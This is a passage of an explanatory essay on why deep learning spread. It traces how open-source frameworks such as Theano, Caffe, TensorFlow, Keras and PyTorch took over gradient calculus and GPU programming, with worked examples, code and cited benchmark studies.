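# Why deep learning spread so quickly: free software libraries, Python and shared code

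## What it took to build a neural network before the shared tools

Deep learning is a way to teach computers a task from examples by training neural networks with several layers. In 2010 a few university groups specialised in it. By 2020 it was also used by companies, hobbyists and researchers in biology, chemistry, medicine and the earth sciences. Around 2010, people building a network did much of the work by hand, which took calculus, programming for graphics cards and often months of effort. By 2020 free software could do that work, and the builder only had to write a short script in Python, a general-purpose programming language. As of 2026, AI systems often write the script.

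The skill barrier is the knowledge and labour a person needs to build a working neural network. The easiest way to judge how high it was in 2010 is to look at a real network from that year.

### A network that reads digits

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that reads handwritten digits. The team trained it on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 small grey images, and tested it on 10,000 more. They built five versions, and the smallest is the easiest to follow.

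An image enters the network as a list of 784 numbers, the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 square. The first layer holds 1,000 units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The 1,000 outputs feed a second layer of 500 units, which feeds a last layer of ten, one for each digit. The unit with the highest output gives the answer. The smallest version of the network has 1.34 million parameters, which are its weights and biases.

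Nobody chooses 1.34 million numbers by hand. They start out random, so the first answers are guesses, and training corrects them. For this the builder needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network was on an example: given a picture of a 3, the loss is large if the unit for 3 stays low. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its entry. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, writes the step as

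θ ← θ − ε · ∂L(z, θ)/∂θ

where θ stands for all the parameters, z for the example, L for the loss and ε for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. If a weight's entry in the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. Many builders average the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step. Cireşan's team took a step after every image, 60,000 of them in each pass through the data.

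Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the sums within a layer do not depend on one another. Graphics cards (GPUs) suit this work because drawing a three-dimensional scene also means doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, traces the idea to 2004, when Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network almost twenty times faster on a GPU. By 2010, Cireşan and colleagues were training networks 40 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Their smallest network still took 23 hours to train, and their largest, with 12 million parameters, took nearly five days. At that ratio, the largest would have taken about half a year without the GPU.

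### The builder's jobs

Researchers had to prepare their data before training a network. Cireşan's team rescaled each brightness value from the range 0 to 255 to a number between −1 and 1. At the start of every pass, they also rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 images so that the network was rarely trained on the same image twice. They rotated 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees, half the limit for other digits, because the two look alike. Such choices required some knowledge of statistics, image processing and the data itself. Bengio's guide describes several other treatments, such as taking logarithms to reduce extreme values, to be chosen by trial and error.

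Deriving the gradient was a job for calculus. A weight in the first layer affects the loss only by way of everything after it, so the builder works backwards from the loss with the chain rule. In Bengio's notation

gₐ = Σₛ gₛ · ∂oₛ/∂oₐ

The gradient at any point a in the calculation is the sum, over every point s that a feeds directly, of the gradient at s times the effect of a on s. Textbooks gave the result for plain networks like the digit reader, and Cireşan's team followed one of these textbooks. A new kind of layer or a new loss required new algebra and new code, and Bengio complained that hand-derived gradients led to "verbose, brittle code". Software that derives gradients automatically was only then reaching the field.

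Until 2007, Cireşan and colleagues recall, the only way to program a graphics card was to recast the calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year the chip maker NVIDIA brought out CUDA, a language close to C. A small program that carries out one operation on the card is called a kernel, and the digit reader needed separate kernels for passing numbers forward, passing gradients back, adjusting weights and warping images. The programmer decides how each kernel splits its operation among many parallel threads. The backward kernel, for instance, copies weights into fast memory in patches of 32 by 32 but spaces the rows 33 apart, because at 32 the threads would have to wait for the same memory bank. Such details have nothing to do with digits or learning. Writing the GPU code, which one of the paper's four authors did, took fluency in C and a close knowledge of the hardware. Even so,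 the forward kernel kept only 3% of the card busy when it reached the ten-unit last layer.

Choosing an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and starting values depended largely on experience. Cireşan's team reduced the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 during training and drew the starting weights at random between −0.05 and 0.05. If all the weights began equal, the units of a layer would receive the same corrections and stay copies of one another. Bengio counts ten or more such settings in a deep learning method, and five settings with six candidate values each already make 7,776 combinations. He suggests 0.01 as a first learning rate but says it would be foolish to rely on it alone. He also says that research groups disagreed about much of this advice and that often nobody had formally tested it, which made the choices hard for a newcomer without an experienced colleague.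 Experts needed time too. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs.

Debugging was awkward because a wrong derivative seldom stops the program. The network still trains, but less well, and the builder cannot easily tell whether the cause is a bug or a bad learning rate. The standard check, which Bengio recommends, is to change one parameter by a tiny amount, recompute the loss, and compare the change in loss with the change calculated from the coded gradient. The builder needs to know enough numerical analysis to tell a rounding error from a mistake in the code.

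Builders had to choose a network's settings using a validation set, separate from the test images. If they tried many settings and reported the best score on the test images, that score would come out too good, because they had used the same images to choose. Cireşan's team chose the network with the lowest validation error, and their headline figure is its error rate on the test digits, 0.35%. Choosing by the test images would have given them 0.32%.

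Putting a model into use also required software engineering skills. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that few toolboxes could run the best models off the shelf, and that those few were often too slow for commercial work. Many companies' systems were written in C++, and many of their machines had no suitable graphics card, so they could not simply use research code unchanged.

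Building even a network that someone else had already designed and published could take "months of work by a researcher or engineer", according to Jia and colleagues. Outside computer science, Mirko van der Baan and Christian Jutten surveyed neural networks in geophysics in 2000 and found them too expensive and too complex to be of real value, as Dramsch (2020) recounts in *70 Years of Machine Learning in Geoscience in Review*.

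### The software of the time

In 2010, someone building a neural network could start with existing software. MATLAB, a commercial environment for matrix calculation, had a neural network toolbox, and universities gave away simulators such as the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, in which users could assemble and train standard designs on screen. WEKA, from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, let them load a table of data and train a model from menus. *Open-Source Machine Learning* (Hornik, Buchta and Zeileis, 2007) ranked WEKA and the statistics language R among the leading free environments for such work. These programs did the calculus for the designs they contained. Anyone who wanted a different design, or a network big enough to need a graphics card, had to write code.

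Torch, a programming library that Dramsch dates to 2002 and Dean to 2003, went further. Each of its building blocks held both a formula and its derivative, so a builder could join blocks without working out the gradient of the whole. Torch therefore spared its users part of the calculus well before 2010, but it was slow compared with later tools that used graphics cards. *Theano*, a 2010 paper by Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues, reports timings for several tools on a network with 784 inputs, one layer of 500 units and ten outputs. Their own library, also called Theano, ran 44 times as fast on a graphics card as Torch 5 did on an ordinary processor. Using the card made Theano 5.8 times as fast, but it made MATLAB, through an add-on called GPUmat, only 1.4 times as fast. The team was testing its own product, and the comparison favours the card because it calculated at lower precision than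 the processor. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain why Cireşan wrote kernels by hand.

Researchers had written better code, but much of it stayed on their own hard disks. In October 2007, sixteen researchers argued in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007) that few of their colleagues published the programs behind their papers. They wrote that the papers alone often left out what was needed to rebuild a method, and that rebuilding one "can easily take months". Work on a complicated method therefore stayed with the few groups that already had it running, and newcomers had to redo what others had done. The researchers called for open-source software, which anyone may read, use, change and pass on under a licence. They were writing about machine learning in general, with neural networks as one method among many, and their main example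 of toolboxes that shared code came from support vector machines, a rival technique.

They mainly blamed incentives. One well-known method had 766 citations for its paper and 78 for the free software that implemented it, so a researcher who polished code was giving up credit. They also said that some researchers feared exposing poor programming, and that vagueness could help a new method get past reviewers. They proposed that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* review and publish software in its own right, with a short description, the source code and an open licence, and the journal agreed. *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a blog post by someone who had helped to plan the scheme, explains that resources follow recognition and citation, so software needs a form that people can cite.

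Some colleagues objected that researchers understand an algorithm only after writing it from scratch. Sonnenburg and his co-authors replied that this is true of a method's high-level steps but not of every routine beneath them, since hardly anyone rewrites a sorting function. Their evidence was weaker. They had an informal survey in which about a third of the journal's authors said their systems were unavailable, but their claim that sharing would speed up the field was a forecast. They conceded that hard evidence for the benefits of openness was very difficult to get and that they were arguing on moral, ethical and social grounds.

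### From Theano to JAX

The software that followed was open source from the start, and much of it consisted of frameworks, which are libraries of parts for building and training neural networks.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Theano, University of Montreal | Python library that turns typed formulas into gradients and GPU code |
| 2011 | Torch7 | New version of Torch, programmed in the language Lua |
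| 2012 | cuda-convnet, Alex Krizhevsky | GPU code for image networks, the basis of AlexNet |
| 2013 | Caffe, University of California, Berkeley | Framework for image networks, with trained models included |
| March 2015 | Keras, François Chollet | Short, simple commands, at first on top of Theano |
| 9 November 2015 | TensorFlow, Google | Framework for anything from phones to data centres |
| 2016 | PyTorch, Facebook | Python framework that researchers took to quickly |
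| 2018 | JAX, Google | Python library that combines automatic gradients with a compiler |

The year given for Theano is that of its first paper, but Bergstra and colleagues had been developing and using it since January 2008. Around the time of his ImageNet win, Krizhevsky shared cuda-convnet but not the final AlexNet program. The Computer History Museum published AlexNet's original source code only in March 2025, after five years of talks with Google. Hsu notes that many public copies called AlexNet are other people's reconstructions from the paper.

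Dean, who ran Google's research division when he wrote, credits open-source frameworks with greatly enlarging the set of people who can use machine learning well. Raschka, Patterson and Nolet (2020), in *Machine Learning in Python*, also describe a lower barrier to adoption, and give part of the credit to GPU computing. Dean, Patterson and Nolet all had an interest in the tools they credit, since Google gives away TensorFlow and NVIDIA, where Patterson and Nolet worked, sells GPUs. Dramsch, writing as a user of the tools, finds that the skills that matter in geoscience have moved from mathematics and software development towards validating models, statistics and knowledge of the subject, which suggests that only some of the builder's tasks went away. Cireşan and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from their digit reader, that progress in hardware may count for more than progress in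 algorithms and software.

The claim to test is that free tools removed enough of these jobs to change who could build a neural network. If the tools mostly saved time for people who already knew how, something else must explain why deep learning spread, perhaps cheaper computing, larger datasets, or the fact that after 2012 the method worked.

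## How frameworks took over the calculus and the graphics-card code

Deriving the gradient and programming the graphics card took the most specialised training of any job facing someone building a neural network in 2010. Frameworks now do both for any network made of standard parts. They compute the gradient by automatic differentiation, a method for calculating exact derivatives of a program. For the graphics card, they use kernels that specialists have already written.

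### One neuron, forwards and backwards

A program does arithmetic in small steps, such as adding two numbers or taking a logarithm, and calculus textbooks give the derivative of each step. Software can therefore differentiate a whole program by using the chain rule to combine these derivatives. Neural networks use a version of this method called reverse mode, which takes two passes.

Take a neuron with one input, x = 2, a weight w = 0.5 and a bias b = 0.1. Its activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The target is 2, and the loss is the square of the difference between output and target. In PyTorch the builder types:

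```
loss = (torch.relu(w * x + b) - 2) ** 2
loss.backward()
```

The first line runs the forward pass. As it calculates, PyTorch records each operation and how it feeds the next. This record is called the computation graph. The second line runs the backward pass. It starts with the number 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to itself, and works back through the graph, multiplying by the derivative of each operation.

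| Operation | Forward pass (read down) | Derivative of the operation | Backward pass (read up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply w by x | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 2 (the value of x) | −1.8 × 2 = −3.6, the gradient for w |
| Add b | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 | −1.8 × 1 = −1.8, the gradient for b |
| ReLU | 1.1 | 1, as 1.1 is positive | −1.8 × 1 = −1.8 |
| Subtract the target | 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 | 1 | −1.8 × 1 = −1.8 |
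| Square | (−0.9)² = 0.81 | 2 × (−0.9) = −1.8 | 1 × −1.8 = −1.8 |

So ∂L/∂w = −3.6 and ∂L/∂b = −1.8. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. A training step with a learning rate of 0.05 adds 0.18 to w, making it 0.68, and 0.09 to b, making it 0.19. The output is now 0.68 × 2 + 0.19 = 1.55, and the loss has dropped from 0.81 to 0.2025.

In a larger network, one number often feeds several later operations, and its gradient is the sum of the contributions from each. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, use the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. x₂ affects y through both the product and the sine. The product term contributes 2 and the sine term contributes −cos(5), or about −0.28, so the gradient for x₂ is 1.72. The same backward pass gives the gradient for x₁, which is 5.5.

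The framework records only the operations that ran, so the program can include loops and "if" statements, which would be hard to differentiate by hand.

Theano computed the gradient slightly differently. In a later paper, also called *Theano* (2016), the Theano Development Team explains that the software turns the user's formulas into a graph before any numbers go in. Most operations carry a rule that produces the formula for their own derivative. Theano walks the graph backwards, applies these rules, and adds the new formulas to the same graph. It then rewrites the graph to compute repeated expressions only once, turn xy/y into x, and replace log(1 + x) with a version that stays accurate when x is tiny. (If x is 10⁻²⁰, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 + x to 1, so the logarithm comes out as zero.) Some of this rewriting is essential, because a carelessly written derivative formula can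 grow exponentially longer than the original, a problem that Baydin and his co-authors call expression swell.

Caffe was less flexible than Theano. Its building blocks were whole layers, and Jia and colleagues gave each one a forward and a backward pass. Users listed the layers in a text file and didn't have to work out any derivatives. To add a layer that Caffe lacked, they had to program both passes themselves, whereas a Theano user could usually just type the formula.

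### Why the backward pass is cheap

The obvious way to get a gradient without calculus is to change each parameter slightly and measure how the loss changes. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the neuron's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.806404. Dividing the change in loss by 0.001 gives −3.596, close to the exact gradient of −3.6. This method, called finite differences, takes about one extra forward pass for every parameter.

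Reverse mode finds the whole gradient using a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass, however many parameters there are. Baydin and colleagues put the multiple at always below six and typically two to three. If a network has a million parameters and a forward pass takes a thousandth of a second, a single training step would take about 17 minutes with finite differences and two or three thousandths of a second with reverse mode. With one step for each of the 60,000 MNIST images, a single pass through the data would take nearly two years with finite differences and two or three minutes with reverse mode.

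Reverse mode saves time because a network has many parameters but only one loss. It works backwards from the loss and finds the derivatives for all the parameters in one sweep. Software can also carry derivatives forwards, from a parameter towards the loss, but this takes a separate sweep for each parameter. Baydin's team timed the methods on a formula from physical chemistry. With 8 variables, finite differences took 6.9 times as long as evaluating the formula, and reverse mode took 2.2 times as long. With 50 variables, the figures were 28.6 and 2.0.

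Reverse mode needs extra memory because the software has to keep results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. In the worst case, storage grows with the number of operations, so a graphics card that can run a network may not have enough memory to train it. Some programs save memory by keeping only some of these results and recomputing the rest.

Automatic differentiation was not new in 2010. Baydin and his co-authors trace the ideas to the 1950s and the first published description of reverse mode to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. In 1980 Bert Speelpenning wrote a program that applied it automatically to code in a general-purpose language. Neural network researchers independently invented the same procedure for neural networks several times, called it backpropagation, and made it famous in 1986. Yet according to the survey, researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation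 were largely unaware of each other until recently. One exception was the LUSH system, released in 2002, which combined automatic differentiation with a programming language for neural networks. Because the mathematics had been available for decades, it doesn't explain why deep learning spread when it did. Theano's contribution was to put automatic differentiation in a free Python library that also produced code for graphics cards.

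### From a line of Python to the graphics card

Consider another line that a builder might type:

```
y = conv2d(images, filters)
```

A convolution, the main operation in networks for images, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across each image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products.

Python is slow at arithmetic and does almost none of it here. Raschka and colleagues explain that the usual solution is a library with a Python interface and internals written in faster languages such as C++ and CUDA. The typed line first calls an operator, the framework's general entry for "convolution", which does not yet specify any hardware. In a step called dispatch, the framework checks where the data are stored and in what number format, then selects a matching kernel. Each kernel works on one kind of device (Goldsborough, 2016, *A Tour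 of TensorFlow*), so an operator needs separate kernels for the processor and the graphics card. If training requires a gradient, the framework also records the operation. It then starts the kernel on the card, and Python can usually move on to the next line while the card works.

The kernel itself often comes from the card's maker. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, a library of neural network operations. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) explain in *cuDNN* why convolution kernels needed specialists to write them. Written directly, convolution is seven nested loops with eleven settings, such as image height and filter width. A kernel tuned for some settings may be slow at others, and each new generation of cards requires retuning.

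cuDNN turns convolution into matrix multiplication, for which NVIDIA already had a very fast routine. For example, a colour image of 3 by 3 pixels might be processed with two filters of 2 by 2. Each filter covers 12 numbers at a time, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and it fits on the image in four positions. The filters become the two rows of a 2 × 12 matrix, and the four patches of image become the columns of a 12 × 4 matrix. Their product is a 2 × 4 matrix that holds all eight outputs. Because the patches overlap, the second matrix repeats some pixels up to four times, and with 11-by-11 filters it could repeat them up to 121 times. cuDNN avoids filling the card's memory with these copies by assembling the matrix piece by piece in a small, fast memory on the chip.

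Adding cuDNN to Caffe made training 1.36 times as fast on a standard image network, and the user only had to set one option at installation. The library also ran well on two generations of NVIDIA cards without any retuning by users, reaching 23–35% of the older card's maximum speed and 30–51% of the newer card's. Depending on the test, cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of the second version of Krizhevsky's convolution code. The cuDNN paper was written mostly by NVIDIA employees, but there is little reason to doubt that a programmer could now train a standard image network without writing any parallel code.

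Cireşan's team had needed a programmer who knew the card's memory banks. A few years later, someone using Caffe or Theano could move a network from processor to graphics card by changing a setting. Caffe copied data to and from the card when needed, and Theano could time several of cuDNN's convolution methods at run time and keep the fastest. For networks made of standard parts, users no longer had to derive gradients by hand or write the backward pass and the graphics-card kernels, and they had little need to check derivatives.

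The builder still had to choose the data, the loss, the network's design and the training settings. The single neuron shows how such choices can go wrong. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same gradient moves w to 2.3 and b to 1.0. The output jumps to 5.6, and the loss rises from 0.81 to 12.96. If w had started at −0.5, the sum entering ReLU would have been −0.9 and the output zero. ReLU is flat there, so both gradients are zero and the neuron learns nothing from this example, however many training steps are run. The framework reports no error in either case, because it has calculated everything correctly.

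### When there is no fast kernel

Someone with an unusual idea for a network can often build it from existing operations, and the framework will compute the gradient, but the network may not run fast. Barham and Isard (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* that frameworks had made standard networks fast while gradually making new kinds of network harder to explore.

Barham and Isard's main example is the capsule network, a design for image recognition in which units pass on small groups of numbers instead of single ones. Its inventors hoped it would better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. A convolution between capsules ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor, but neither NVIDIA's libraries nor the frameworks had a fast kernel for it on graphics cards. Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate kernels automatically. Even for an ordinary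 convolution, an hour's search could produce code eight times slower than the best available. Another search took about 17 minutes to produce a kernel faster than a hand-written CUDA one, but a full network may need many kernels. The best option in both TensorFlow and PyTorch was to rearrange the data until existing operations could handle them, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

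Barham and Isard see a self-reinforcing cycle. Graphics cards are hard to program, so specialists perfect a few large kernels, and frameworks offer operations that match them. Researchers build what those operations allow, which gives the specialists little reason to support anything else. This cycle can block even modest improvements. For example, referring to an array's dimensions by name, such as "height" or "colour", would be more convenient than referring to them by position. But the kernels require dimensions in a fixed order, so a language with named dimensions is awkward to connect to them, and nobody writes kernels that support named dimensions while no popular language has them.

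Sara Hooker, then at Google, made a broader argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main historical example is deep learning. Most of its components existed by 1989, but the processors of the time were bad at large matrix multiplications, and the field took off only after researchers began using graphics cards, which were designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats; a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited the rival approach of reasoning by logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to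 write.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse as companies designed chips specifically for neural networks. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers had good reason to design for operations that customers already used heavily.

It is hard to establish how much research this has diverted. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily test whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may have faded because they were not good enough. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers also influence hardware, since writing algorithms and software for chips that are not yet common helps create a market for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) still raises the worry about newer designs, suggesting that hardware tuned for Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, could hold back alternatives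 such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages.

Shared kernels made a certain family of networks easy for a very large number of people to use, but the same investment left anyone working outside that family at a disadvantage. This doesn't hurt a newcomer who wants to classify photographs, but a researcher with a new kind of layer may still have to learn CUDA.

### Moving code to another chip

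Frameworks are also meant to let the same Python run on different hardware. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested this on an NVIDIA graphics card and on a TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. Hooker was one of the team, so the study is not an independent check on her argument.

They counted how often each function of TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX appeared in a large public collection of Python files. From each framework they took the 20 most common functions, and then five at random from each tenth of the full ranking. After exclusions, this left 65 functions for TensorFlow and 63 each for PyTorch and JAX. They tested each function with the tests its framework's developers had written, adapted so that everything ran on the chip in question. A function failed completely if it did not run at all, and partially if only some of its tests failed.

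| Framework | Graphics card: partial failure | Graphics card: complete failure | TPU: partial failure | TPU: complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.11 | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch 1.12 | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least in part. Among PyTorch's 20 most popular functions, the rate was 46%. The most common cause across the frameworks was that nobody had written the kernel. Some PyTorch functions also failed on number formats that the TPU did not support. JAX did far better because its developers at Google had built it around XLA, the compiler that produces code for TPUs, while PyTorch reached the TPU through a separate add-on.

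Code that ran on the TPU was often much slower. Every PyTorch function that the team could time on both chips took longer on the TPU, and 81.4% took more than ten times as long. Sorting took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.157, about 6,000 times as long, while a standard convolution took only 1.46 times as long. But 91.8% of JAX functions were faster on the TPU.

The 44% failure rate represents 28 of 63 functions, and a different sample could easily have given a rate ten points higher or lower. Some partial failures came from tests that required more precision than the TPU's number format offers, which might not matter in training. The timings probably exaggerate the slowdown, since the team ran short, isolated functions, while real training spreads the startup time over hours. Even so, missing kernels are an obstacle for a builder who has only learned Python. A line that works on one machine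 fails on another, and fixing it may require the hardware knowledge that the framework was supposed to replace.

### Compilers that write the kernels

One answer is to have software write kernels when a program needs them. PyTorch 2, a later version than the one Mince's team tested, came out in 2023 with a function called torch.compile that does this. *PyGraph* (2025) explains that ordinary PyTorch handles operations one at a time, so it cannot combine them. With torch.compile, a component named TorchDynamo collects a series of operations from the user's Python into a graph. A second component works out the graph for the backward pass in advance, according to *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026). A third, TorchInductor, turns both graphs into kernels. It can call NVIDIA's libraries for standard operations and generate the rest in Triton, an open-source, Python-like language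 for kernels that OpenAI developed.

The main gain comes from fusion. Without it, the neuron's multiplication, addition and ReLU can each require a separate kernel that reads numbers from the card's memory and writes the result back. A fused kernel reads the numbers once, does all three operations and writes once. Theano fused such operations years earlier, but PyTorch's compiler works on ordinary Python code, which the builder can write and test without thinking about graphs.

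PyTorch's developers reported that, across more than 180 models, compiling made training 1.41 times as fast on average and running the trained models 2.27 times as fast. *Flashlight* (2025) repeats these figures. *TorchBench* (2023) found smaller speedups of 1.30 and 1.46 times, respectively. It also left out some models because the new compiler did not yet support all of PyTorch, and in some cases memory use on the graphics card rose more than fivefold. Both sets of results mostly concern existing models. *Flashlight* addresses Barham and Isard's complaint more directly by extending the compiler to speed up variants of attention, the central operation in Transformers. Researchers might otherwise have to write kernels for these variants by hand.

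Compilers have also made it easier to support new chips. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes how a compiler lets PyTorch code run on MTIA, a chip that Meta designed for its own data centres. The engineers listed every combination of operation, number format and array size used in ten of the company's models and tested the compiler on each. It passed 94.5% of the tests for running models and 94.7% of those for training them, and most of the failures came from limits of the chip. PyTorch did much worse on the TPU in 2023, but the tests were different. Mince's team sampled functions from the whole library, including rare ones, while Meta's engineers tested what their models already used. Tests like Meta's would miss an operation that no existing model uses, such as the one a capsule network would have needed in 2019.

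Compiling a model still has drawbacks that a user cannot see from the Python code. Before each run, PyTorch has to check that its stored kernels fit the current inputs. This adds a delay, and *Trident* (2026) finds that existing shortcuts do not remove it. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines compiler faults that can produce a program that runs normally but returns wrong numbers. A user who suspects such a fault can run the model again without torch.compile and compare the results.

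## How frameworks became easy to use, and why companies gave them away

A framework that computes gradients and supplies kernels can still be hard to use. By 2016 several frameworks did both jobs, and the main difference a newcomer would have noticed was how much they had to learn before they could run a first network. A small digit classifier with 79,510 parameters illustrates this difference. It takes the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, passes them through one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, and gives a score to each of the ten digits.

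### The same classifier in NumPy, TensorFlow 1, Keras and PyTorch

NumPy is Python's standard library for arrays, which are grids of numbers. A builder who has only NumPy writes out the whole calculation. Here `batches` supplies the images and their labels, 64 at a time:

```
W1 = np.random.uniform(-0.05, 0.05, (784, 100)); b1 = np.zeros(100)
W2 = np.random.uniform(-0.05, 0.05, (100, 10));  b2 = np.zeros(10)

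for images, labels in batches:
    Y = np.eye(10)[labels]                  # 3 becomes 0001000000
    h = np.maximum(0, images @ W1 + b1)     # hidden layer with ReLU
    e = np.exp(h @ W2 + b2)
    p = e / e.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)    # ten probabilities per image
    dz = (p - Y) / len(images)              # the backward pass starts here
    dh = (dz @ W2.T) * (h > 0)
    W2 -= 0.1 * h.T @ dz;       b2 -= 0.1 * dz.sum(axis=0)
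    W1 -= 0.1 * images.T @ dh;  b1 -= 0.1 * dh.sum(axis=0)
```

The lines for `e` and `p` are the softmax function, which turns ten scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right digit. If the network gives a picture of a 3 only a 0.2 chance of being a 3, the loss is 1.61. The program never calculates the loss, because training needs only the gradient. For each score, the gradient is the probability minus the right answer, so for the score of the 3 it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The builder has to derive that result and carry it back through both layers. The term `(h > 0)` is the derivative of ReLU, and without it the program would still run, but with the wrong gradients. The builder also needs to know that the exponential of a score above about 709 is too large for the computer to store and turns the probabilities into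 "not a number".

In TensorFlow 1, the calculus is gone:

```
x  = tf.placeholder(tf.float32, [None, 784])
y  = tf.placeholder(tf.int64, [None])
W1 = tf.Variable(tf.random_uniform([784, 100], -0.05, 0.05))
b1 = tf.Variable(tf.zeros([100]))
W2 = tf.Variable(tf.random_uniform([100, 10], -0.05, 0.05))
b2 = tf.Variable(tf.zeros([10]))
h  = tf.nn.relu(tf.matmul(x, W1) + b1)
z  = tf.matmul(h, W2) + b2
loss = tf.reduce_mean(tf.nn.sparse_softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits(
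           labels=y, logits=z))
step = tf.train.GradientDescentOptimizer(0.1).minimize(loss)

with tf.Session() as sess:
    sess.run(tf.global_variables_initializer())
    for images, labels in batches:
        sess.run(step, feed_dict={x: images, y: labels})
```

Yet this program is longer than the NumPy one, and most of it, everything above the blank line, only describes a computation graph. The placeholders mark where data will enter, and `minimize` adds the operations for the gradient and the update. The program calculates nothing until the builder opens a session and uses it to run part of the graph. Until then even the weights have no values, and a builder who forgets the line that initialises them gets the message "Attempting to use uninitialized value". Printing `h` to inspect the hidden layer produces `Tensor("Relu:0", shape=(?, 100), dtype=float32)`, which describes a point in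 the graph but contains no results.

Keras needs neither a session nor a training loop:

```
model = keras.Sequential([
    keras.Input((784,)),
    keras.layers.Dense(100, activation="relu"),
    keras.layers.Dense(10, activation="softmax")])
model.compile(optimizer="sgd", loss="sparse_categorical_crossentropy")
model.fit(images, labels, epochs=5)
```

PyTorch keeps the loop, in ordinary Python:

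```
model = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(784, 100), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(100, 10))
optimiser = torch.optim.SGD(model.parameters(), lr=0.1)

for images, labels in batches:
    loss = nn.functional.cross_entropy(model(images), labels)
    optimiser.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    optimiser.step()
```

`Dense` and `Linear` are ready-made layers. Each creates its own weights and biases and sets their starting values, so the builder only needs to know how many numbers go in and come out. Keras also has default settings for most of what Cireşan's team chose from experience. It calculates a range from the first layer's size, here −0.082 to 0.082, and draws that layer's weights from it. It also shuffles the images and trains on 32 at a time. The default learning rate for "sgd" (plain gradient descent) is 0.01, which Bengio suggested as a starting point.

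Differences between frameworks' defaults can be hard to spot. The Keras loss in this program takes probabilities, so the last layer includes softmax. PyTorch's `cross_entropy` takes raw scores and applies softmax itself. Someone who copies the softmax layer from Keras into PyTorch applies it twice, and the network learns more slowly with no error message. Leaving out `zero_grad()` also harms training without an error message, because PyTorch then adds each new gradient to all the earlier ones.

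Some mistakes do produce an error. Certain collections of digit images label the digit zero as 10, while all of these programs number the digits from 0 to 9. On an ordinary processor, a label of 10 has these results:

| Program | Message | Line it points to |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | index 10 is out of bounds for axis 0 with size 10 | The line that converts the labels |
| TensorFlow 1 | Received a label value of 10 which is outside the valid range of [0, 10) | `sess.run`, followed by a long list of calls that includes the line defining the loss |
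| Keras on TensorFlow | The same, under the heading "Graph execution error" | `model.fit` |
| PyTorch | Target 10 is out of bounds | The line that calculates the loss |

Error messages are worse on a graphics card. TensorFlow gives no error, and the loss becomes "not a number". PyTorch stops with "device-side assert triggered", often at a later line, because Python keeps running later lines while the card is working. Error messages also improved slowly. TensorFlow's team did not shorten the lists of calls or go through all the messages in TensorFlow and Keras to make them clearer until 2021, six years after TensorFlow's release (Gadde and Gordon, *What's new in TensorFlow 2.7*, 2021).

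### Graphs and eager execution

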